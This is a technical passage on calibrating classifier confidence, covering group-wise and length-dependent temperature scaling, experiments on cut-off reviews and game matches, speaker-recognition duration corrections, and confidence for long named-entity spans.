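Calibrating each group separately can help a great deal, but not always enough to make a system useful. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a study of software that detects voice disorders, found that separate calibration improved on a global correction, in some cases by a large margin. The system had worked well for only one group, which was not visible in the score over all speakers. Even after separate calibration, every other group had a normalised cross-entropy above 0.9, while a system that used only how common each outcome was would score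 about 1.

To use a separate temperature for each group, a developer must know the group of every new input, and *Local Calibration* (2021) notes that this is often impractical. Temperatures fitted to small groups are also noisy, so several small groups can share one, as *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes for classes that the network rarely predicts.

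Groups that seem important may not need different temperatures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a temperature for each range of skin tones in a classifier of skin conditions, using between 131 and 1,950 calibration images per group. The results were nearly the same as with a global temperature. The researchers suggest that some groups were too small. But separate fitting made little difference even in the two groups with more than 1,500 images, so skin tone probably predicted little of the miscalibration. A correction based on atypicality did better in every group without using skin tone, but it also included an offset for each class, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the temperature.

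Inputs often belong to several groups at once, and just five yes-or-no properties give 32 combinations. *Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated on each of many overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that this can be approximately achieved for any collection of large groups. The original algorithm repeatedly looks for a group with a calibration error and adjusts the predictions there, without using temperatures. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes multicalibration's limited use in industry to three problems: developers have to specify the groups by hand, the methods scale badly, and they can make the NLL worse. Holding data back for multicalibration is also not always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites tests in which ordinary calibration sometimes gave better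 results on subgroups.

Groups create jumps at their boundaries. If "short" means fewer than 50 words, a text of 49 words gets a confidence of 0.70 and a text of 50 words gets 0.95. A smooth function avoids this and uses all the calibration data at once. For instance, temperature could follow a power of the length $\ell$:

$$T(\ell) = A\,\ell^{-b}$$

This formula has two parameters, as many as fitting a separate temperature to each of two groups, but it gives a temperature for every length. If the short texts in the example all have 10 words and the long ones 100, the fit is $A = 8.2$ and $b = 0.54$. A text of 32 words then gets a temperature of about 1.26, between those of the short and long texts. But a text of 1,000 words gets 0.20, which turns a logit gap of 2 into a confidence of 0.99996, even though the calibration set has no texts of that length. Holding the temperature constant for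 lengths outside the calibration set's range prevents this extrapolation.

Fitting a function can save a lot of data if the function has roughly the right shape. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) compares a fitted curve with separate bins for correcting confidence. Reaching a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples with a suitable curve and $B/\varepsilon^2$ with $B$ bins. The same reasoning applies to groups of inputs, since each group needs enough examples of its own. But a curve of the wrong shape leaves an error that more data won't remove.

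A small neural network can learn to predict a temperature from the classifier's logits or internal features. This makes fewer assumptions about how the temperature varies with the input, and nobody has to choose the relevant property in advance. However, the network has many more parameters to fit, and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is harder to check. The extra flexibility doesn't always help. On datasets with equally common classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' correction, which used a quadratic function of atypicality, performed about as well as Joy and colleagues' predictor, which had millions of parameters.

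The choice of inputs to the predictor matters as much as the predictor's size. In the worked example, a network that receives only the logit gap must give every text the same temperature, because the gap is always 2. To vary the temperature, it would need the text's length or features that reflect it. With more classes, the logits contain more information, but a temperature may not be flexible enough to use it. In Zhan and Shen's tests on CIFAR-100, predicting the temperature from the logits instead of using a global one lowered the ECE only from 4.44% to 4.32%. Replacing the temperature with the same nonlinear curve for every image's logits lowered it to 2.46%, and letting the curve vary between images lowered it to 1.89%.

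## Temperature that depends on sequence length

Length is an easy property to base a temperature on, because a program can measure it for any sequence. It matters especially when a classifier has to answer before the sequence is finished, as when a help page suggests an article while a customer is still typing, or a bookmaker updates the odds during a match. A football team leading 1–0 is much more likely to win with a minute left than at half-time, so a classifier should be more confident of a win late in the match, even if the score is the same.

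In *Temporal Probability Calibration*, Leathart and Polaczuk (2020) made the temperature depend on how much of the sequence the classifier has seen. They first measured the ECE of three kinds of network on film reviews cut off at different lengths. Two were worse calibrated on short fragments than on long ones, and the third was worse on long ones.

### A temperature for each step, or a curve

If predictions come at fixed steps, such as the rounds of a game, the simplest method is to fit a separate temperature for each step. To fit the temperature for step 5, a developer cuts the calibration sequences after that step, runs the classifier on them and minimises the NLL as usual. Each temperature needs enough calibration sequences that reach its step, and few may reach the last steps.

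For texts of varying length, Leathart and Polaczuk multiply the logits by an inverse temperature that follows a curve:

$$g(t) = \gamma - \alpha\, e^{-\beta t - s}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the fragment divided by the length of the longest calibration sequence. The formula has four parameters, but $\alpha$ and $s$ together set only one amplitude, $A = \alpha e^{-s}$:

$$g(t) = \gamma - A\, e^{-\beta t}$$

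For example, $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 0$ give the same curve as $\alpha = 2$ and $s = 0.693$, so their individual values have no meaning. This redundancy doesn't make the fitted curve worse. The curve starts at $\gamma - A$ and approaches $\gamma$ as the text gets longer, at a rate set by $\beta$.

For a fixed $\beta$, $g$ is linear in $\gamma$ and $A$, so the NLL is convex in both, as it is in a global inverse temperature. Only the search for $\beta$ could end at a local minimum that isn't global. Leathart and Polaczuk report that standard solvers fitted the curve reliably.

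With $\gamma = 0.9$, $A = 0.6$ and $\beta = 3$, a logit gap of 3 between two classes gives these confidences, compared with 0.95 before scaling:

| Length $t$ | $g(t)$ | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.93 |

The curve levels off, so a text far longer than any in the calibration set gets a temperature of about 1.11. This avoids the excessive confidence that the previous section's formula, a power of length, produced for very long texts.

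Scaling with this curve is guaranteed to leave accuracy unchanged only while $g(t)$ is positive. The formula doesn't ensure this, although Leathart and Polaczuk state that accuracy is unchanged. If $A$ is 1.2 instead of 0.6 in the example, $g$ is negative for all fragments shorter than about 10% of the maximum length. At $t = 0.05$ it is −0.13, so the logit gap of 3 becomes −0.40 and the classifier predicts the other class with confidence 0.60. This could happen if predictions on the shortest fragments were barely better than chance. Because the curve only rises or only falls, developers can rule out negative values by checking it at the shortest and longest lengths they expect.

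### Tests on cut-off reviews

Leathart and Polaczuk knew of no public data for tasks like these, so they made fragments from two collections of reviews. The first contained film reviews averaging 233 words, with 20,000 for training, 5,000 for calibration and 25,000 for testing. The task was to predict whether each review was positive. The second contained Amazon food reviews averaging 85 words, with 450,000 for training, 50,000 for calibration and 68,484 for testing. The task was to separate reviews with four or five stars from the rest. The researchers cut each calibration and test review at five random points.

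They trained three kinds of network ten times each, with different random seeds. A deep averaging network takes the average of the vectors that represent the words, ignoring their order, and passes it through further layers. A network with gated recurrent units (GRU) reads the words in order and keeps a running summary. The third was BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. The table gives averages over the ten runs, in the order no scaling, global temperature, length-dependent temperature:

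| Reviews and network | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Film, averaging | 0.646, 0.548, 0.497 | 0.107, 0.110, 0.034 |
| Film, GRU | 0.464, 0.458, 0.450 | 0.076, 0.089, 0.072 |
| Film, BERT | 0.593, 0.592, 0.577 | 0.098, 0.114, 0.085 |
| Food, averaging | 0.412, 0.386, 0.340 | 0.048, 0.152, 0.037 |
| Food, GRU | 0.233, 0.229, 0.226 | 0.039, 0.047, 0.038 |
| Food, BERT | 0.533, 0.534, 0.521 | 0.172, 0.157, 0.162 |

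The length-dependent temperature had the lowest NLL in all six comparisons and the lowest ECE in five. On the film reviews, it lowered the NLL by 0.008 to 0.051 compared with a global temperature. By the approximation in the previous section, fitting two extra parameters to 5,000 reviews should raise the NLL through overfitting by only about 0.0002, which is much less than these gains.

The ECE results are less certain because they varied widely between runs. For the averaging network on film reviews, ECE without scaling had a mean of 0.107 and a standard deviation of 0.077. Leathart and Polaczuk ranked the three methods in each run and tested whether their average ranks differed. The length-dependent temperature was significantly better than no scaling in all six comparisons on NLL, but in only two on ECE. With ten runs and three methods, average ranks had to differ by more than 1.04 to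 be significant, so the test would not separate even a method that came first in every run from one that came second in every run.

The averaging network gained the most, mainly on short fragments. Leathart and Polaczuk suggest that it is overconfident there because it doesn't represent length, so it can't learn to make less confident predictions from only a few words. A single "terrible" also moves an average of three words much further than an average of 200. The GRU network had already learned to make less confident predictions at the start of a review. On film reviews it gained only on longer fragments, perhaps because it loses information about the first words. The researchers did not test these explanations.

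The BERT results are weak evidence about transformers in general. Leathart and Polaczuk froze BERT's pretrained weights and trained only the final layer, whereas developers often update all the weights. The resulting classifier was poor. Its NLL on film reviews was 0.593, not far below the 0.693 it would get by always giving both classes a probability of 0.5.

On the larger food dataset, the GRU and BERT networks improved only slightly. Leathart and Polaczuk conclude that length-dependent scaling is especially useful when training data are limited. But the amount of data may not be the reason, because the food reviews were also much shorter than the film reviews, and the averaging network still improved a lot on the food dataset.

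How the networks were trained may also matter. Leathart and Polaczuk describe cutting only the calibration and test reviews into fragments. If the networks learned from complete reviews, the fragments were a mild distribution shift, and training on fragments might have removed some of the miscalibration without any scaling. The researchers do not report a comparison with networks trained on fragments.

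### How a global temperature can improve NLL but worsen ECE

A global temperature raised the ECE in five of the six comparisons, although it lowered the NLL in the same five. The ECE rose most for the averaging network on food reviews, from 0.048 to 0.152.

Suppose half the fragments are short, with a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 85%, and half are long, with a gap of 2 and an accuracy of 90%:

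| Temperature | Confidence, short | Confidence, long | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.473 | 0.076 |
| 1.67 for all | 0.916 | 0.768 | 0.415 | 0.099 |
| 2.31 short, 0.91 long | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.374 | 0 |

Without scaling, the classifier is badly overconfident on short fragments and slightly underconfident on long ones. NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the global temperature that minimizes it is well above 1. This temperature halves the calibration error on short fragments, from 13.2 points to 6.6, but raises the error on long ones from 1.9 points to 13.2. Overall ECE rises because it weights every point of error equally.

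Leathart and Polaczuk saw a similar pattern when they plotted ECE against length. The global temperature usually did as well as the length-dependent one in one range of lengths and worse on either side, especially for film reviews. That range depends on the mix of fragment lengths. Cutting reviews at random points produces more short fragments than long ones, because only long reviews can supply long fragments, and this pulls the global temperature towards the value that suits short fragments.

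### Rounds and scores in a video game

Leathart and Polaczuk also predicted the winners of matches in the video game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The first team to win 16 rounds wins the match, and a 15–15 draw leads to overtime. They used 2,907 of the 12,362 matches for calibration and 704 for testing. The inputs to the GRU network were statistics about each round, such as the score and the number of surviving players.

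They fitted one set of temperatures by round number and another by score difference. They had expected score difference to work better, because a match that reaches the last rounds is usually between teams of similar strength and may still be hard to predict.

| Temperature | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.3830 | 0.0316 |
| Global | 0.3815 | 0.0290 |
| By round number | 0.3793 | 0.0235 |
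| By score difference | 0.4062 | 0.0450 |

Making the temperature depend on round number helped a little. The improvement over the global temperature was statistically significant in NLL but not in ECE, whose standard deviation between runs was about 0.012.

Using the score difference was worse than not scaling at all. Leathart and Polaczuk suggest that this is because a two-round lead means little in round 2 but a lot near the end. That would explain why using the score difference didn't help, but not why it made the results worse. On the calibration set, a fitted temperature can't have a higher NLL than a temperature of 1. With about 16 groups and 2,907 matches, ordinary sampling error should add only about 0.003 to the NLL on new matches, but the increase was 0.023.

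Large leads are one possible cause. If every team with a 12-round lead won its calibration match, the fitted temperature for that lead would fall towards zero, and a single comeback in the test matches would then incur an extremely large penalty. Leathart and Polaczuk do not examine this possibility.

The global temperature improved ECE between rounds 5 and 16 and at the end of matches, but worsened it in the rounds between those periods. This suggests that the ideal temperature does not rise or fall steadily during a match. The exponential curve could not follow such a pattern, but separate temperatures for each round can.

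### A fragment is different from a short text

In the review experiments, "length" means how much of a text the classifier has seen. The first 50 words of a 233-word review may not include the writer's verdict, whereas a complete 50-word review normally does. The complete short review may even be easier to classify than a long one if people who write little tend to be blunt. The curve gives the 50-word excerpt and the complete 50-word review the same temperature because it depends only on the number of words.

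The experiments therefore don't show whether the natural length of a complete text predicts miscalibration. A curve fitted to fragments could make a classifier underconfident on complete short texts. Developers who classify complete texts should fit the curve to complete texts, and those who receive both kinds could fit a separate curve to each. (The length of a name within a text, or of an answer written by a language model, is different again.)

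While a text is still being written, the classifier also can't calculate what share of it has arrived. Fifty words could be a whole review or a tenth of one. Recordings with a fixed total length do not have this problem.

Longer inputs can improve a classifier's accuracy without improving its calibration. *In-context classification* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that receives some labelled examples in its input before it classifies a new one. More examples at test time always lower its error, but their effect on calibration is less simple and also depends on pretraining. It is therefore safer to measure the effect of length than to assume that longer inputs are better calibrated.

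### Deciding early about a time series

Some systems must decide when to stop collecting measurements and choose a class, for example when doctors need a quick diagnosis. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a survey with a benchmark, describes a common design that uses about twenty classifiers, one for every 5% of the series. The benchmark applies Platt scaling to these classifiers. With two classes, this is the separate-temperature method plus an offset at each step.

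Calibration matters here because the stopping rule usually has the same settings at every step. Suppose a system stops as soon as confidence reaches 0.9. If the classifier for the first 10% of the series is overconfident, the system often stops there and makes mistakes that waiting a little longer would have prevented.

The benchmark, which scored methods by a combined penalty for errors and delay, also tested them without calibration. Calimera, which predicts whether waiting will reduce the total penalty, did much worse without it, while a simple confidence threshold did only slightly worse. These results are evidence that calibration improved decisions, but they don't measure calibration directly. The benchmark also compared calibration at every step only with no calibration, so one correction shared by all steps might have done just as well.

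Another approach keeps the original confidences and sets a different stopping threshold for each step. *Early Classification of Time Series* describes work by Ringel and colleagues that does this for text, with thresholds chosen to control the error rate. With two classes, a threshold for each step can produce the same stopping decisions as a temperature for each step, because halving $g(t)$ is equivalent to requiring twice the logit gap. But the thresholds don't provide a probability that people with different costs can use.

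The word "calibrated" can also describe methods that limit how much accuracy a system loses by stopping early, as in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a study of lakes that form on top of glaciers. Such a limit does not imply that confidence matches accuracy at each sequence length.

### The duration of speech

Speaker recognition researchers were correcting for length years before Leathart and Polaczuk. Their systems score how likely it is that two recordings have the same speaker. Mandasari, Saeidi and colleagues (2013), in *Quality Measure Functions for Calibration of Speaker Recognition Systems*, included the duration of the recordings in the formula that calibrates this score. *The IDLAB VoxSRC-20 Submission* (2020) gives the intuition that a system should be more confident when it has more audio, and suggests capping the measured duration so that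 unexpectedly long recordings have less effect.

Several of these corrections add a number to the score instead of multiplying it. For example, *The Intelligent Voice 2016 Speaker Recognition System* (2016) uses the term

$$-0.2\sqrt{t}$$

where $t$ is the duration of the test recording in seconds. The term is −0.4 for 4 seconds of speech and −1 for 25 seconds. It compensates for the fact that the best threshold for accepting a match changes with duration, which takes an offset rather than a temperature. The practice continues in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026), which adds weighted logarithms of both durations to the weighted score, along with measures of noise and other signs of quality.

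Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, made both the multiplier and the offset depend on duration. Calibration improved consistently, and sometimes dramatically, on datasets not used in training, and they consider the dependence on duration a key reason. But their system also adapts to other properties of the recording, and they trained its scoring and calibration stages together. When they kept the scoring stage fixed and adjusted only the calibration, they did not get the same benefits, so the result gives only limited support for post-hoc correction by length.

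An offset could also help with unfinished texts. If 80% of reviews are positive, the predicted probability that a review is positive should be 0.8 before its first word arrives, but raising the temperature pushes the prediction towards 0.5.

### The position of a character in a word

Software that reads words in photographs usually produces one character at a time. Its confidence in the word is the product of its confidences in the characters. In *On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models*, Slossberg, Anschel and colleagues tested whether the temperature should depend on the character's position. They used a separate temperature for each of the first five positions and a sixth for all later ones, because long words are too rare to fit a temperature for every position.

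Averaged over eight recognisers, the ECE for whole words was 5.98% without scaling, 1.75% with a global temperature and 1.67% with the six temperatures. Using six temperatures helped four recognisers, made no difference to three and made one worse. Slossberg and colleagues fitted all the temperatures by minimising the ECE, so these results don't show whether the NLL also improved.

The gain may be small partly because a global temperature already affects long words more. If it lowers the confidence in each character from 0.99 to 0.97, the confidence in a three-letter word falls from 0.97 to 0.91, and in a ten-letter word from 0.90 to 0.74.

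Huang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Selective Label Smoothing for Calibrating Sequence Recognition Model*, took length into account during training. They started from label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true class a probability slightly below 1. If the target is 0.95 for each character, the target for a ten-character word is only 0.60. They avoided this by smoothing each character less in longer sequences. For a sequence of $L$ characters, the amount taken from the true class is

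$$a_L = 1 - (1 - a)^{1/L}$$

where $a$ is the amount intended for the whole sequence. With $a = 0.05$ and ten characters, each character's target is 0.995. The method also smooths only those characters that the network often gets wrong after a particular preceding character.

A global temperature still gave a lower ECE than this training method on three of the four text recognisers and both speech recognisers tested. For WeNet, one of the speech recognisers, the ECE was 14.9% without correction, 7.0% with the training method and 3.0% with a global temperature. But the training method improved accuracy on most of the recognisers.

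The accuracy of the other speech recogniser, ESPNet, fell from 62.1% to 59.9% after temperature scaling, even though a positive temperature never changes the top class at any single step. Slossberg and colleagues describe a mechanism that could explain this. When a recogniser searches among whole sequences, it compares products of many probabilities, and a temperature can change the order of those products. In their own tests, however, scaling made such searches slightly more accurate.

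How hard an input is to recognise may be more informative than its length. Peng (2023), in *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration*, found that overconfidence in text and speech recognisers is related to this difficulty, and adjusted the correction for each sample to match.

### Length corrections with a different aim

Some methods correct confidence for length without trying to make it match accuracy. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) studies language models that fill a gap in a text and must first choose the length of the missing passage. The models' confidence is artificially high for very short passages, so the method corrects it with a fitted function of length. The correction improves the choice of length, but this does not show that the corrected confidence equals the probability of being right.

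Transformers can also use a length-dependent temperature in their attention mechanism. Attention gives every position in the input a score and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights, which determine how much each position contributes to the next layer. As the input gets longer, the same total weight is divided among more positions. If one relevant position scores 5 points higher than all the others, it gets 60% of the weight among 100 positions but only 1.5% among 10,000. It would need a lead of about 9.6 points to keep 60%. Some designs therefore multiply attention scores by a factor that increases with the length of the input.

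Scaling attention scores with a temperature that depends on sequence length is mathematically similar to temperature scaling, but the softmax runs over positions in the input instead of classes. Its purpose is to help the network find relevant information in long inputs. Changing this temperature alters the network's internal calculations and can change the predicted class, and the final class probabilities may still need calibration.

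## Temperature that depends on entity length

A name inside a text has a length of its own, however long the text is. Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding such names and giving each one a type, for example person, disease or gene. Many recognisers do this by sorting every word, including punctuation marks, into three classes. B marks the first word of a name, I marks any later word of the same name, and O marks a word outside all names. (With several types of name, there is a B and an I for each type.)

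Jeong and Kang (2021), in *Regularization for Long Named Entity Recognition*, proposed RegLER, in which a temperature depends on the number of words in a name. One of their examples is the biomedical name "foot - and - mouth - disease virus L protease", which has ten words, counting the hyphens. "Foot" should get the tag B and the other nine words should get I.

Long names are hard partly because a predicted name normally counts as correct only if its type and both its boundaries match the annotation. If a recogniser tags each word correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 98% of one-word names right but only 82% of ten-word names. This name also contains "and" and three hyphens, which almost always appear outside names elsewhere. If the recogniser tags "and" as O, it splits the name into pieces that count as false predictions, and the whole name counts as missed.

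### How RegLER uses length

RegLER starts from statistics about how strongly each word is associated with each class in the training data. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

Here $p(c \mid w)$ is the share of occurrences of word $w$ that have class $c$, and $p(c)$ is the share of all words that have that class. Suppose "and" is O in 99% of its occurrences, I in 0.8% and B in 0.2%, while the shares for all words are 90%, 5% and 5%. The PMI scores are then 0.10 for O, −1.83 for I and −3.22 for B. A softmax turns them into a distribution of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03.

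This is a bias distribution, which represents what one would guess from the word alone. During training, RegLER combines it with the network's output and computes the loss on the combination. Because the bias distribution already supplies the word statistics, learning them reduces the loss less, and learning to use the context reduces it more.

For words in names longer than one word, RegLER flattens the bias distribution with a temperature

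$$T = 1 + \lambda L$$

where $L$ is the number of words in the name. Jeong and Kang used values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and the example command on Jeong and Kang's code page sets it to 0.03.

| Words in the name | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.03$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2.0 |

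According to the paper's text and diagram, the temperature acts on normalised PMI scores. If these are probabilities, the effect depends on the next step. Raising them to the power $1/T$ and rescaling is equivalent to ordinary temperature scaling of the raw scores. For "and" in the ten-word name, with $T = 1.30$, this lowers the probability of O from 0.85 to 0.77. Dividing the probabilities by $T$ and applying a second softmax would lower it to 0.47, but the second softmax alone would already lower it to 0.52. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which of these the software does, since the choice could matter more than the value of $\lambda$.

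### What the temperature does during training

Debiasing methods of this kind usually combine the two distributions by multiplying them class by class and dividing by the total. Suppose the network currently assigns probabilities of 0.6 for I, 0.3 for O and 0.1 for B to both "and" and "protease" in the long name. Suppose also that the bias distribution for "protease" is 0.80 for I, 0.15 for O and 0.05 for B.

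| Word (true class I) | Network alone | Combined, $T = 1$ | Combined, $T = 1.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| protease | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The further the combined probability of the true class is below 1, the harder training pushes the network towards that class. For "and", the bias distribution favours the wrong class, so the push is strong, and the temperature weakens it slightly. For "protease", the bias distribution favours the right class and leaves the network little to learn, and the temperature leaves it a little more by flattening the distribution. In a long name, the network must therefore rely less on the bias distribution for the typical words, and the untypical words dominate training somewhat less.

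At inference, RegLER removes the bias distribution and its temperature, so no temperature divides the logits of the final predictions. Despite the similar formula, RegLER is not post-hoc calibration, because its temperature changes what the network learns.

Removing the bias distribution could even make calibration worse. If training made the combined probabilities exactly right, the network alone would give the true probabilities divided by the bias distribution and rescaled. In the example above, when the context reveals nothing about whether "and" belongs to a name, the true probability of O is 0.99, but the network alone would give 0.90, the share of O among all words. Real training won't make the combined probabilities exactly right, and I am assuming that the method multiplies the two distributions, but this possibility is a reason to measure calibration after such training rather than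 assume that it has improved.

### The effect on F1

Jeong and Kang did not measure calibration error. They reported recall, the share of annotated names that the recogniser finds, and F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of predicted names that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A post-hoc temperature can't change F1 if each word simply gets its most likely class, but RegLER can, because it changes the network's weights.

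Length scaling is one of RegLER's three components. Jeong and Kang tested the components separately with BioLM-large, a language model pretrained on biomedical text, on disease names (the NCBI-disease dataset) and chemical names (BC5CDR-chemical):

| Components used | F1, diseases | F1, chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Length scaling only | 88.7 | 93.8 |
| The other two only | 88.5 | 93.6 |
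| All three | 89.5 | 94.4 |

Adding length scaling to the other two components raised F1 by 1.0 point for diseases and 0.8 for chemicals. On its own, it raised F1 by 0.6 for diseases and lowered it by 0.4 for chemicals. For chemicals, F1 with all three components was only 0.2 points higher than with none of them.

These differences are small enough to be partly chance. When Hashimoto, Naim and Raman (2022) trained a different model five times to find names in news articles, its F1 had a standard deviation of 1.0 point (*How Does Beam Search improve Span-Level Confidence Estimation in Generative Sequence Labeling?*). The starting figure for diseases is also uncertain, because Jeong and Kang give 88.5 instead of 88.1 elsewhere in their paper for the model without RegLER, with identical recall. If 88.5 is right, length scaling on its own gained 0.2 points, not 0.6.

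If length scaling works as intended, the longest names should gain the most, but the evidence that length scaling in particular helps them is weak. In an appendix, Jeong and Kang varied $\lambda$ and reported F1 for gene names of eight or more words. F1 ranged from 71.1 to 73.1, with no steady trend as $\lambda$ grew. The comparison has no row for $\lambda = 0$, so these scores can't be compared with those from leaving length scaling out. The appendix lists the values of $\lambda$ as 1.01 to 1.09, but these are probably $1 + \lambda$, because a $\lambda$ that large would give a ten-word name a temperature of 11 or more.

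### A training method with measured calibration

Boundary smoothing also changes how a recogniser is trained, but Zhu and Li (2022), who introduced it in *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition*, did test its effect on calibration. Their recognisers consider every possible span (a run of consecutive words) and classify it as a type of name or as no name. In the CoNLL 2003 dataset of news articles, only 0.93% of the 3.78 million candidate spans are names. Ordinary training sets the target probability to 1 for those spans and 0 for all the rest, even spans that differ from a name by a single word.

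Annotators often find an entity's boundaries harder to decide than its type. For example, the name could be "White House" or "The White House", depending on the guidelines. Boundary smoothing therefore takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability from the annotated span and divides it equally among neighbouring spans. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a smoothing distance of one word, "White House" gets a target of 0.8. The four spans that add or drop one word at either end, such as "The White House" and "House", get 0.05 each.

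Zhu and Li found that this smoothing reduced overconfidence, but $\varepsilon = 0.3$ made the recognisers underconfident. With a smoothing distance of one word, 0.3 still gave the highest F1 of the values they tried on CoNLL 2003, 93.65 compared with 93.48 without smoothing. Choosing the setting by F1, as Zhu and Li did, may therefore not give the best calibrated recogniser. Ordinary label smoothing, which spreads probability over types instead of boundaries, slightly lowered F1 on the same data.

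*E-NER* (2023) reports a similar improvement from another change in training, evidential learning, in which the network estimates the amount of evidence for each class. Ordinary softmax confidence was far too high on both datasets examined, while the evidential version's reliability curve was close to the diagonal.

Methods like these need a new training run for each setting, and they can change which names the recogniser finds. Post-hoc scaling avoids both problems. Developers can also train with smoothing and then fit a temperature to correct any remaining miscalibration.

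### Predicted spans and their confidence

A post-hoc temperature based on entity length has to use the length of the recogniser's predicted entity, because the annotations that give the true length are available only during training. If the recogniser finds just "disease virus L protease" in the ten-word name, the predicted length is four, and RegLER's formula with $\lambda = 0.03$ would give a temperature of 1.12 instead of 1.30.

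Developers can calibrate by length even when some predicted boundaries are wrong, as long as they use predicted lengths both to fit the temperature and to apply it. They can then measure on a calibration set how often predicted spans of four words are correct. Fitting with true lengths and applying the result to predicted ones would mix up two different groups of spans. Calibration of predicted spans doesn't cover names that the recogniser misses completely, since these have no span and no confidence.

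A recogniser that tags words has to combine several probabilities into one confidence for the span. If the errors on different words were independent, the probability that a span of $L$ words is correct would be

$$C = p_1(B) \times \prod_{j=2}^{L} p_j(I) \times \bigl(1 - p_{L+1}(I)\bigr)$$

The last factor is the probability that the name ends there. Formulas that use only the words inside the span omit this factor, so they can assign very high confidence to "foot" even when the next word probably continues the name.

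Errors are rarely independent, so calibrated word probabilities don't guarantee a calibrated span probability. Suppose each word of a two-word name is labeled correctly 90% of the time, ignoring errors about where the name ends. The span is right 90% of the time if the errors always occur together, 81% if they are independent, and 80% if they never occur together. The product of the word probabilities is 0.81 in all three cases.

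The alternative is some kind of average. Jagannatha and Yu (2020), in *Calibrating Structured Output Predictors for Natural Language Processing*, use the geometric mean, which is the $L$-th root of the product. For a recogniser based on BERT, *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses the ordinary mean. The choice makes a large difference for a ten-word span:

| Method | All ten words at 0.98 | Nine words at 0.99, one at 0.40 |
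|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.98 | 0.93 |

In the last column, the span can't be right more than 40% of the time if the word probabilities are calibrated, because one wrong word makes the whole span wrong. Both means exceed 40% because they average the doubtful word with more confident ones. They are convenient inputs to a later correction because they don't automatically shrink as names get longer, but they aren't probabilities that the span is correct.

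Another decision is whether to fit the temperature to words or to spans. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* fits it to the NLL of individual words but measures ECE for whole names. Most words are outside names and easy to classify, so they can dominate the fit. They can also make a recogniser look much better calibrated than it is on names. In Hashimoto and colleagues' results on news articles, ECE was 0.011 when they included everything the model had labelled O, but 0.075 for the names alone. A more direct way to calibrate names is to collect the predicted spans in the calibration set, mark each as correct or incorrect, and fit the correction to those marks.

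### Measured calibration of entity spans

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, measured the effect of a single temperature on GLiNER, a family of small recognisers that score whole spans directly and so don't need to combine word probabilities. Chaganti used them without further training on three collections: news sentences (CoNLL), social media and other informal text (WNUT), and 93 long articles from news feeds. The table gives ECE before and after scaling:

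| Model | News sentences | Informal text | Long articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER-small | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.36 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| GLiNER-medium | 0.27 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.28 |
| GLiNER-large | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.17 |

The fitted temperatures were far above 1. Scaling removed about 40% to 65% of the error, but the remaining error was still large, especially on long articles. Chaganti concludes that a post-hoc fix suffices, which seems optimistic for spans whose confidence is still off by 28 points on average. The scores were more useful for ranking spans than as probabilities. The AUROC for separating correct spans from incorrect ones was between 0.76 and 0.86, and scaling leaves it unchanged, as in any two-class case.

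The lack of an offset may explain some of the remaining error. Recognisers usually report only spans that score above a threshold, often 0.5. If fewer than half the reported spans in some range are correct, their confidence should fall below 0.5, which requires an offset like the one in Platt scaling.

*Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026) provides some support for this from a different recogniser, CALON. Its training gives less weight to candidates that are not names, which distorts the probabilities. Correcting for that weight and refitting the calibration lowered the average ECE for entities from 0.33 to 0.23, with little change in F1. The same steps lowered it from 0.25 to 0.10 for relations. The remaining error for entities suggests that the training weights were not the only problem.

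Hashimoto and colleagues improved span confidence without any temperature. Their model writes out the labelled names as text, and the simplest confidence for a name is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They compared this with a method that takes the five most likely complete outputs and divides the total probability of those containing the name by the total for all five. This reduced the ECE for names from 0.075 to 0.030 on news articles and from 0.119 to 0.023 on questions about restaurants, but it stayed at 0.039 on requests to a virtual assistant.

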